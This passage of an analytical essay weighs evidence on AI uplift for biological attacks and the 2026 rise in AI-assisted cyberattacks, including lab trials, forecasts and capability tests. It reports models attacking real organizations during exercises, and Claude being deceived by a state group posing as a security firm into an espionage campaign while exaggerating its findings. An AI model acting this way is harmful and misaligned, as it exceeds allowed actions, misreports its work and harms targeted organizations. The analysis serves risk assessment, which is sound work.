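With so few teams, a null result was likely whether or not AI helped. If AI had raised scores by one standard deviation, enough to lift an average team above about 84% of the teams without AI, a comparison of four teams against eight would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting that effect. The teams also used models that sometimes refused to answer, so the trial measured the combined effect of the models and their safeguards.

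OpenAI published a larger trial the same month, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. They randomly gave half of each group GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The biologists given GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. On a 10-point scale, AI raised the average accuracy of answers by 0.88 points for biologists and 0.25 for students, and average completeness by 0.82 for biologists and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant.

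OpenAI had used a stricter threshold for significance than the usual 5%. Making more comparisons raises the chance that one will look significant by luck, so researchers often divide the threshold by the number of comparisons. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus objected that this correction was too strict for a safety test, and that the biologists' gain in accuracy would have been significant without it.

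Marcus's objection has merit. The correction reduces false positives but makes real effects easier to miss, which is usually the worse error in a safety test. With 25 biologists in each group, a large true effect of 0.8 standard deviations has about a 79% chance of passing the usual threshold for statistical significance. Correcting for ten comparisons, for example, lowers that chance to about 46%. Still, a gain of 0.88 points out of 10 on a written plan is modest whether or not it is statistically significant. OpenAI called the uplift mild at most and the result inconclusive, and did not claim to have shown that GPT-4 was safe.

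*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, says early controlled studies found "limited evidence" that general-purpose models added much to what people could do with the internet. That is accurate, but a hurried reader could easily think the studies found evidence of a limited effect.

### The Active Site trial

Written plans do not show whether novices can do the laboratory work, where many biologists expected them to fail. Much of that work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing rather than by reading. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI could make up for a lack of it. They ran the trial at Active Site, a research nonprofit, from June to August 2025 and published the results in February 2026.

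The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they worked on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All materials were low-risk. Participants received goals but no instructions, had to work out which supplies they needed, and could try each task as often as they liked. The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

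The design was careful in other ways too. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance, so they could not pick a more striking one later. The measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that large AI companies set up, partly funded the study, but Hong and colleagues report that funders had no authority over the design.

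Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

### How easily the trial could have missed a doubling

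Far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had expected, which made the trial less able to detect an effect of AI. They had chosen its size to give a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 18.8% to 40.4%. Using the completion rate in the internet group, they later calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

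Given five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed at least 13, more than two and a half times the rate, for a significant result on the test that Hong and colleagues used. If AI had truly doubled the completion rate, the AI group would have had about ten completions on average. The trial would have needed about 280 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

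By Bayes' rule, such a result should lower the estimated probability that AI doubled the odds, but it does not rule out a doubling. Suppose someone thought it equally likely that AI doubled the odds and that it had no effect. A null result would occur 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds and about 95% of the time if it had no effect, so a null result should lower the estimate for a doubling from 50% to about 40%. The actual counts are stronger evidence against a doubling, because the AI group finished slightly behind. They fit no effect about 2.6 times as well as they fit a doubling of the completion rate, which would lower the estimate from 50% to about 28%.

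The trial is much stronger evidence against a very large effect. Its confidence interval is narrow enough to show that AI less than tripled the completion rate, but not that AI less than doubled it. Active Site's summary concludes that the data give "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

The result is even firmer in absolute terms. The 95% interval for the AI group's completion rate runs from about 2% to 13%, so it is very unlikely that a quarter of such novices could have done the work with the AI of mid-2025. A policymaker who feared that chatbots had already made it easy for most science students to build a virus had good reason to worry less after February 2026.

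### Signs of modest help

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, as Active Site's figures show.

| Task | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
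| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

None of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The largest difference, in growing cells, came close to significance (p = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, and the AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. But Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, so this result could easily be due to chance.

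They also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent. Someone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the first three, so a few able people in one group can put that group ahead at every step. In a statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people get further was 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

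Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate of the overall effect. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. (The main result has the same upper limit by coincidence.) Under their statistical model, there was an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive.

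This pooled estimate was post hoc: the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data. Researchers who do this can unintentionally settle on a method that gives a more interesting answer. Here the motive was reasonable, since the planned analysis had too few completions, and three alternative models gave broadly similar averages. But the estimate depends on the assumption that success at one task is informative about the effect on others. For the core tasks as a set, the observed ratio was 0.79 and the model's estimate was 1.32. The difference comes from the individual tasks, including the warm-up, not from additional people who finished.

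A small positive effect fits the evidence best. A 1.4-fold increase would be worth knowing about, but it would raise a 6.6% completion rate to only about 9%.

### Why AI did not help more

One explanation is that text cannot teach manual skills. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Novices may also be bad at using AI. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, even though a photograph of unhealthy cells might have got them useful advice. But people who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells.

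In November 2026, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio offered a third explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They went through the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice. They focused on one step of the DNA task, choosing the right pieces from a list, which people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the correct materials, but only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that most had failed at the physical lab work.

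But many of the 56 people had requested several pieces, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used both a correct combination and a suitable method in their last attempt. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The researchers acknowledge that the people who chose wrongly might have failed in the laboratory anyway.

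The reanalysis concerns the reason for the null result and leaves the comparison between the two groups unchanged. That reason matters a great deal for predicting the results of later studies. A more accurate chatbot could help a lot if wrong answers held people back, but may not help much if poor manual skills did. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue more generally that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is not a reliable safeguard.

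### Four times as accurate on a computer

A second study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict the first. It found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). ("Dual-use" knowledge can serve good or harmful ends, and "in silico" means on a computer.) The eight sets of tasks consisted of difficult biology questions and design and programming problems, and participants spent up to 13 hours on the longest. Hong and colleagues used many of the same models.

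Zhang and colleagues also had results on four question sets from experts who used the internet but not AI. The novices with AI beat these experts on three of the four, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. It is more revealing that the AI models often did better alone than with a novice's help, since second-guessing a correct answer only makes it worse. A novice can gain a great deal on such tasks by copying the model's answer, but can't culture living cells that way.

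The ratio also doesn't show how low the scores were. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post, points out that accuracy was about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so the novices with AI still failed most of the time. The study was also small, with 57 participants, who could not be blinded to which group they were in. But the lower end of the interval for the ratio is still 2.63, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

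Both results can be correct, because they concern different kinds of work. Participants in the laboratory trial had to do their own reading and planning, so a fourfold improvement in every kind of planning should have raised the number who finished, unless something else was stopping them. Many did face another obstacle, either a lack of manual skill or a particular question that the models got wrong. An average over eight sets of computer tasks could not have shown which question would stop them.

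People can reach different conclusions by citing only one of the studies, since the laboratory trial found that AI gave no significant help and the computer study found that it made novices four times as good. The laboratory trial is better evidence of the danger from novices, because an attacker has to make something physical. The computer study is more useful for judging how much AI could help people who already have the laboratory skills.

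### What forecasters expected

Before anyone knew the results of the laboratory trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compared the predictions with the outcome. The table gives the median prediction for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks.

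| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters overestimated the effect of AI, and the superforecasters came closest. The trial's results are inconsistent with the median prediction of a 27% completion rate for the AI group. If that had been the true rate, the chance of four or fewer completions among 77 people would have been about one in a million.

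The forecasters expected AI to multiply the completion rate by about 2.25. This lies inside the trial's confidence interval, so the trial does not contradict their view of AI's relative effect. The virologists, whose forecasts were the least accurate overall, expected a factor of only about 1.3, almost the same as the later pooled estimate for the core tasks. Their biggest mistake was to think that almost a third of novices could do the work without AI, perhaps because experts forget how hard their skills were to learn.

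The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who answered a second survey lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A drop of this size is sensible, because the results were surprising but the trial had low power and concerned only one of several ways such an outbreak could start. The forecasters had also seen one another's estimates by then, so the trial may not account for the whole change.

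In the second survey, respondents estimated the risk if the trial were repeated with newer models. Their median estimate rose to 0.7% for a result in which 25% of the AI group succeeded and only 5% of the internet group did. So they treated the trial as evidence that could raise or lower their estimate, and a good search for harm must be able to do both.

### Novices, trained people and the best performer

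The laboratory trial tested novices, but an attacker may be a trained scientist. Scientists with graduate training led the weapons work of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefense researcher sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Such people can ask better questions, recognize a wrong answer and carry out a correct one. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the biologists gained more from AI than the students on both measures, though neither gain was statistically significant.

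A later trial with biologists did find a significant effect. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report that accompanied the model) describes how biologists with PhDs planned a dangerous project on paper. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable, and nobody tried to carry them out. But the higher scores suggest that the null result for novices in the laboratory may not apply to everyone.

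Others think novices matter more because there are so many of them. Which group matters more depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose 1,000 untrained people want to make a biological weapon and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, while ten trained people each have a 1 in 100 chance. The expected number of successes is 0.01 for the untrained group and 0.1 for the trained group. If AI doubles everyone's chances, it adds ten times as much danger through the trained group. If there were 100,000 untrained people instead, it would add ten times as much through the untrained group.

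Trials also measure averages, whereas an attack needs only one success. A sample of 77 AI users has about a 7% chance of including anyone in the top 0.1% by ability. If AI helps most people only a little but greatly helps a rare, gifted and persistent user, a trial of this size would probably miss that effect. Paid volunteers who stop after four hours may also try less hard than someone motivated by a cause.

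Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants had a working laboratory and did not have to buy supplies or hide their work. Hong and colleagues also simplified some of the tasks and did not ask participants to combine them into one project. A 5% completion rate therefore does not mean that 5% of novices could build a dangerous virus. AI might have helped with the stages that the trial left out, or it might have been useless for them. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

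### Larger samples and weaker comparisons in 2026

Later in 2026, Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights reported a large-scale study of attack planning, in which each participant played an attacker and wrote a plan. The participants had a little scientific training but no expertise. Some planned without AI, some used an unreleased model from the start, and others wrote a plan without AI and then revised it using the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

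Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if it was both statistically significant and large enough to matter. They confirmed it for radiological weapons but not for chemical, biological or nuclear ones. They set the criteria in advance and used a larger sample than RAND's early trial, so their biological result is better evidence that AI adds little to a plan on paper. However, failing to confirm material uplift does not rule it out. The radiological result also shows that averaging over all four kinds of weapon could have hidden a real effect in one of them.

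Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) illustrates how little the field's habits had changed by November. Reflection, an AI company, had 20 novices plan a dangerous biological project on paper using either its new model, Beam, or Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The two groups' results did not differ significantly, and Reflection took this to show that Beam gave no material uplift. If ten people used each model, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was about 1.3 standard deviations, which is a very large effect.

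Reflection's comparison is also narrower than the others, because both groups had AI. If Beam and Kimi K3 were equally dangerous, the trial would show no difference. Comparing a new model with one that people can already use is a fair way to measure its marginal risk, but a series of such comparisons can miss a steady rise in total risk. If each new model raised an attacker's chances by 20% over the one before, small trials would probably not detect any single increase, yet after five models the chances would be about 2.5 times as high.

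### How soon a trial expires

METR reports that AI companies released four new frontier models while the laboratory trial was running. Hong and colleagues gave participants two new models as they came out, but one came out in the sixth week and the other in the last. The trial's main models were already old when the paper appeared, and by December 2026 its results applied to AI from about 18 months earlier. Later researchers can use the trial as a baseline, but it can't show what later models do.

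After seeing the results, the forecasters expected slow change, predicting that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Rodriguez and colleagues think newer models could give greater uplift because they make fewer of the old mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. A repeat with enough participants could settle much of this disagreement. But in November 2026, Reflection described its own laboratory trials of more capable models as still in their early stages.

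METR suggests running a large trial about every six months and relying on quicker tests for each model in between. Staff time is a bigger obstacle than money. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year of full-time work, while its cost of $1.9 million is little for a company that trains frontier models. METR also recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. Some companies had already done so because they could not rule out that their models would help novices.

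A six-month gap is tolerable only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after a trial finds a problem, which it can do when people use the model through its own service. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't take it back, so a trial that finishes after the release comes too late to prevent misuse.

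## What happened in cybersecurity, where measured harm did arrive?

Cyberattacks are the best test so far of how the argument from no measured harm holds up over time, because the harm eventually appeared. In early 2024, the companies best placed to see misuse found that attackers gained little from AI. By late 2026, British and American agencies were reporting waves of AI-assisted break-ins. The early findings were probably right about the models of 2024 but were a poor guide to the next two years. The damage done by waiting is harder to estimate, because defenders could have stopped most of the attacks with methods they already had.

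### Early 2024 to spring 2026

On February 14, 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that OpenAI had closed accounts used by five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used its models for tasks such as translation, background research and debugging code. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that GPT-4 gave attackers only limited help beyond what tools without AI offered. *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (Microsoft, 2024) said the companies had found no significant attacks using the models they monitored closely.

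This was a fairly strong search, because OpenAI could see what the hackers had typed. It had the usual blind spots of company threat reports, but little evidence since then suggests that AI was behind a large wave of attacks in 2024.

Three weeks earlier, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had judged in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that AI would almost certainly increase the number and impact of cyberattacks over the following two years. In a 2025 forecast, the NCSC thought it almost certain that most attackers would concentrate on adapting commercial and open-source models. Neither forecast contradicts what OpenAI and Microsoft found, because the companies were describing the situation at the time.

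Britain's NCSC handled 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to September 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Kaye's *UK faces surge in major cyber attacks, NCSC warns*. The agency did not blame AI. It attributed the increase to Britain's growing dependence on digital systems and a sharp rise in ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), according to TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025). So serious attacks can more than double in a year for reasons other than AI.

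*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025), published in November, describes a campaign that Anthropic noticed in mid-September. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state posed as a security company to trick Claude into attacking about 30 organizations, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation, while people stepped in for a few key decisions. Claude also made the operation harder for the attackers by exaggerating its findings and offering passwords that did not work. Some outside researchers complained that the account had too little technical detail for anyone to check.

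In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported growing evidence of real attacks, but it came from AI companies' own security analyses, which can't show how much extra damage AI causes. In spring 2026 Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the agency's official count of major incidents had held fairly steady at four a week since the previous October (The Record, *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week*, 2026).

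### What capability tests found in the meantime

While the count of incidents was flat, frontier models' abilities were changing fast. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended network. On December 1 the institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest network in every completed run. The testers had hardened that network and had not deliberately planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never managed to take it over.

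The NCSC called the December result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The tests were easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network, the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore do not show that a criminal could take over a well-run company. But anyone who followed them would have known by April that the models' cyber capability had changed in an important way, even though the number of major incidents did not reflect it.

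Officials acted on such signs. In May, Britain's NCSC told organizations to prepare for a flood of urgent software updates because AI was speeding up the discovery of security flaws (The Record, *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*). In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that AI would transform attack and defense and that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

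### Autumn 2026

The rise in attacks began before anyone reported it. On September 22, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. On November 3, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still seen no corresponding rise. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

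These statements can all be true, because the earlier ones compared attacks with an enormous increase in newly discovered flaws, whereas the NCSC found attackers using AI to exploit old ones. Still, a minister who asked in late October whether AI was causing more attacks could have received an honest "not yet", even though the rise had begun several weeks earlier.

American officials also took time to respond. On November 13 the FBI issued an alert about Artex, a free AI tool for testing a network's defenses. Attackers had been using it since at least August, according to the alert, which is reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026). In one campaign, attackers took personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. On December 5 the FBI broadened the warning in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026),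 which describes AI-enabled campaigns against governments, law enforcement and other critical sectors worldwide since at least October.

### Did AI cause the rise?

There is good evidence that many attackers were using AI. The signs include very fast decisions, failed requests that are changed and retried within moments, and, with some attack tools, the tool's own name in the victim's records. Analysts have also reconstructed individual attacks. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina in which the attacker gave only rudimentary instructions and the AI agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly left decisions to AI.

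It is much less clear how many additional attacks AI caused. The NCSC put no public number on its "marked rise". The FBI gave no count of incidents in its December warning, and Skinner (2026) points out in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that it named no victims or culprits. AI-assisted attacks can also increase without an increase in total attacks, if attackers use AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway.

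The best evidence that the total rose comes from Japan and from the security industry. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. Japanese law requires companies to report such breaches, so these figures depend less on press attention than those in an incident database. They may still exaggerate the increase, since one break-in at a shared supplier can lead hundreds of its customers to file reports. It is also only a suspicion that AI played a part in many of the breaches.

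Reuters surveyed 16 cybersecurity, technology and insurance firms about October, and most described a dramatic increase in breaches (Claims Journal, *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, 2026). Eleven gave a figure or trend for their own caseloads. Their median increase was about two-thirds, although some compared October with the previous year and others with the rest of 2026. Sygnia, an Israeli company, saw three times as many attacks as a year earlier. On October 29 alone, it turned away as many victims as it had from January to June.

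Some firms saw much smaller increases or none. Sophos and Huntress had no more incidents than a year earlier. Rapid7 had 41% more, but severe incidents stayed level, and its vice president Christiaan Beek was wary of the idea that AI-assisted hackers were overwhelming defenders. Calls for help rose fivefold among one consultancy's regular customers, but counts of calls are less reliable than caseloads. If one firm turns a victim away, the victim will call another, so several firms may count the same break-in.

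AI probably caused a substantial part of the increase. Attacks rose in several countries within a few months of Artex's release in July, and investigators found AI tools in many of them. But British incidents had more than doubled a year earlier, when AI was not given as the cause, and Beek described "a year-long climb in volume". Nobody has published a good estimate of how many of October's attacks would have happened without AI.

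Statements about single events also need care. The British prime minister said that an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had used AI, and Canada's government said that AI attacks had hit its digital systems (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*). The Reuters story lists the biggest known loss of the month, the theft of $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, among breaches blamed on AI, but doesn't explain what AI did. When outages hit American agencies and Microsoft services in November, officials attributed most of them to technical faults.

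### The lag between capability and harm

The time between a dangerous ability and measured harm depends on where one starts and stops the clock.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A model first takes over the institute's small network (April 2026) | AI-assisted attacks start to rise (September) | About 5 months |
| A model first takes over the institute's small network (April 2026) | The NCSC reports the rise (November 24) | About 7 months |
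| Release of Artex (July 2026) | First known misuse (August at the latest) | Weeks |
| First known misuse of Artex (August 2026) | First FBI alert (November 13) | About 3 months |

Most of the attackers were probably not using the kind of model that succeeded in April, so the progression from that success to the attacks was less orderly than the lag of five to seven months suggests. The NCSC found the attackers using "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to commercial ones, and Loui said that many relied on older models. The software around the model, often called a harness, was newer. It gives the model tools, keeps track of what it has tried and determines when a person should step in.

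Old models therefore became more dangerous without being changed. This weakens Casado's appeal to the lack of measured harm in the years after GPT-2. GPT-2 itself is too weak for any harness to make it dangerous, but a lack of measured harm from a more capable model is evidence only about its use with the tools people had at the time.

People began misusing Artex only a few weeks after its release. Most of the time between its release and the FBI's alert was a delay in noticing the harm, investigating it and warning the public. A government that waits for measured harm also has to wait through that delay.

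Even so, several months were enough for some useful work. The British government tested frontier models on its own networks in a pilot planned for four weeks. The pilot grew into a larger project that found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical. By November the government had allocated £60 million to the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents and was planning a £70 million center to look for weaknesses across the economy. Software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update.

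Legislation was slower. In November the government was still only planning to consult on whether technology companies should be liable for breaches that their insecure products cause.

By the time the harm was on record, it was also too late to stop the tool from spreading, and defense was the only practical response left. Artex's developer withdrew the code in October, but other people had already copied it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596, or 90%, first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers. Earlier action might not have worked either, since the tool had legitimate uses and anyone could download it from the start.

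### Was it a mistake to wait?

Critics of the argument from no measured harm can cite this history as a strong example. People who reasoned from what AI could do were right in 2024 about the direction of the threat and in June 2026 about its timing. The number of major British incidents showed nothing unusual in the spring, and the first official reports of the rise came weeks after it began. Casado's definition of marginal risk would still exclude this harm because it requires a new class of risk, and the NCSC stressed that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", as quoted by Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Yet the NCSC also said the tools had really increased attackers' capability by letting them work faster and search more thoroughly, cheaply and at scale.

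The forecasters were not always right, though. The NCSC's 2024 assessment covered the two years to January 2026, but the rise that the agency attributes to AI came several months later. If a government had responded to the forecast by restricting models like GPT-4, it would have given up more than two years of benefits and might have done little about the open models and free tools that attackers eventually used.

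The NCSC's findings also support a more relaxed view. It wrote that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. The attacks were noisy, which made them easy to detect. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, is among those who compare the coming years to a forest fire, which does widespread damage but also clears the brush that makes fires dangerous. If that is right, society can learn about the danger from many survivable attacks and end up with safer systems. Almost nobody opposes the remedy, fixing old flaws, because it is worthwhile whether or not AI is dangerous.

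But organizations may not prevent preventable harm. Most of these flaws had been known for years, and organizations had left them open to save money or avoid disruption. "For decades, we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap," Horne said in November. Expecting the same organizations to catch up in seven months is optimistic. The people who suffer often have no say either. The 67,000 South Koreans could not have repaired the computers of the companies that held their data.

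Fast repairs also carry risks. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, points out that a bad update can cut off the service it was meant to protect, whereas an attacker who fails can try again. Johnson reports that the American outages in November appeared to come partly from the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

Waiting seems to have been tolerable for routine attacks so far, since firms like Rapid7 saw no rise in severe incidents. But this was partly luck, because nobody who argued for waiting in 2024 could have known that the first big wave would be easy to detect and would rely on old flaws. The NCSC warns that future tools may be stealthier. If the first wave had quietly used unknown flaws, good security practice would have stopped fewer attacks and officials would have taken longer to notice them.

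### Harms that come all at once

Waiting for harm before acting works best when the harm arrives in many small pieces. Suppose a new kind of attack will eventually hit 1,000 companies and cost each $1 million. A government that notices after 50 attacks and stops the rest prevents 95% of the damage. If a single attack causes the same $1 billion loss, a government that acts afterward prevents none of it. The autumn of 2026 resembled the first case, with thousands of separate break-ins and victims who mostly recovered, although data theft cannot be undone.

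Other cyberattacks, such as one that shut down a national power grid, could do most of their damage before anyone had counted it. Horne has warned of a future in which "food isn't on shelves, lights aren't on". Encryption is another example. Skinner mentions a warning from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, that advances in AI could threaten existing encryption standards. If somebody found a practical way to break a widely used standard, every system that still relied on it would be exposed at once, so organizations would have to replace it beforehand, based on mathematical results and expert judgment.

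Capability tests can probably give earlier warning than counts of victims for such harms too, since a test does not need a victim. The lag of five to seven months does not carry over, however, because anyone can copy a cyberattack tool in seconds and try it on thousands of targets, whereas a biological attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The lag for biological attacks could be years, or the ability might never lead to an attack. But the longer the lag, the longer a real danger would go without causing harm, and the less a few years without harm would count as evidence of safety.

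## Does passing a dangerous-capability test show that a model is safe?

A model passes a dangerous-capability test by failing at the task, for example by not finding a way into a practice network. A pass is strong evidence of safety if the task was easy, the model did not come close to completing it, and the testers tried about as hard as a real attacker would. Passes like that have become rarer as models improve. Since 2025 several developers have said that their tests could not rule out a dangerous ability, so they have had to rely on safeguards and on the model behaving well. Testing whether a model will behave well is even harder. In 2026 several models attacked real organizations during cybersecurity exercises, and Anthropic's audits had not revealed that this might happen.

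### From a threat to a release decision

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work through a capability evaluation for cyberattacks. The evaluation starts from a threat, made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, the attacker has technical training but no security expertise, and wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The worry is that a model would let this person work as well as a cybersecurity apprentice.

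Testers cannot let a model attack a real power grid to see whether it would succeed, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that need similar skills. For hacking, they mostly use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model breaks into a practice system and retrieves a hidden string of text called the flag. These are easy to score because testers only have to check whether the model retrieved the flag.

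The testers also need a threshold, which they ideally set by giving the challenges to novices and apprentices who have only web search. Suppose the novices solve 10% and the apprentices 40%. If novices with the model solve 15%, the model has helped a little, but if they solve 40%, it has given them the uplift that the developer feared. Testers may also let the model work alone, since a skilled attacker could build it into an automatic agent that is more dangerous than a chatbot.

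If the score stays below the threshold, the developer concludes that the model cannot provide this uplift, so the developer can release it without special safeguards against that threat. Otherwise, the developer adds safeguards or holds the model back. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to cover at least the easiest routes to harm, because a model that cannot help with a basic attack is unlikely to help with a sophisticated one.

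### Why success proves more than failure

When a model breaks into a practice network, the testers know that it can. Some successes are false, because the model had seen the answer in training or exploited a loophole in the test, but the testers can usually check by reading the record of what it did. A failure is much harder to interpret because it shows only that the model did not succeed on this attempt, with these instructions, tools and time.

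Suppose a model has a 1 in 200 chance of completing an attack on each try. Testers who make ten tries have a 95% chance of seeing no success, so they could accurately report that the model failed every time. But an attacker who makes 1,000 tries has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

The detection probability of a capability test is the chance that the testers would bring out an ability if the model had it. Testers call bringing out an ability elicitation. Goemans and colleagues write that a harness with tools such as a web browser, or extra training on the task, can improve a model's performance dramatically. They want testers to keep refining the harness and training until further effort brings little gain. Even then, testers may miss an ability that someone else could bring out. A foreign intelligence service may have a private collection of software flaws to train the model on,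 and people who discover a better technique have reasons to keep it secret.

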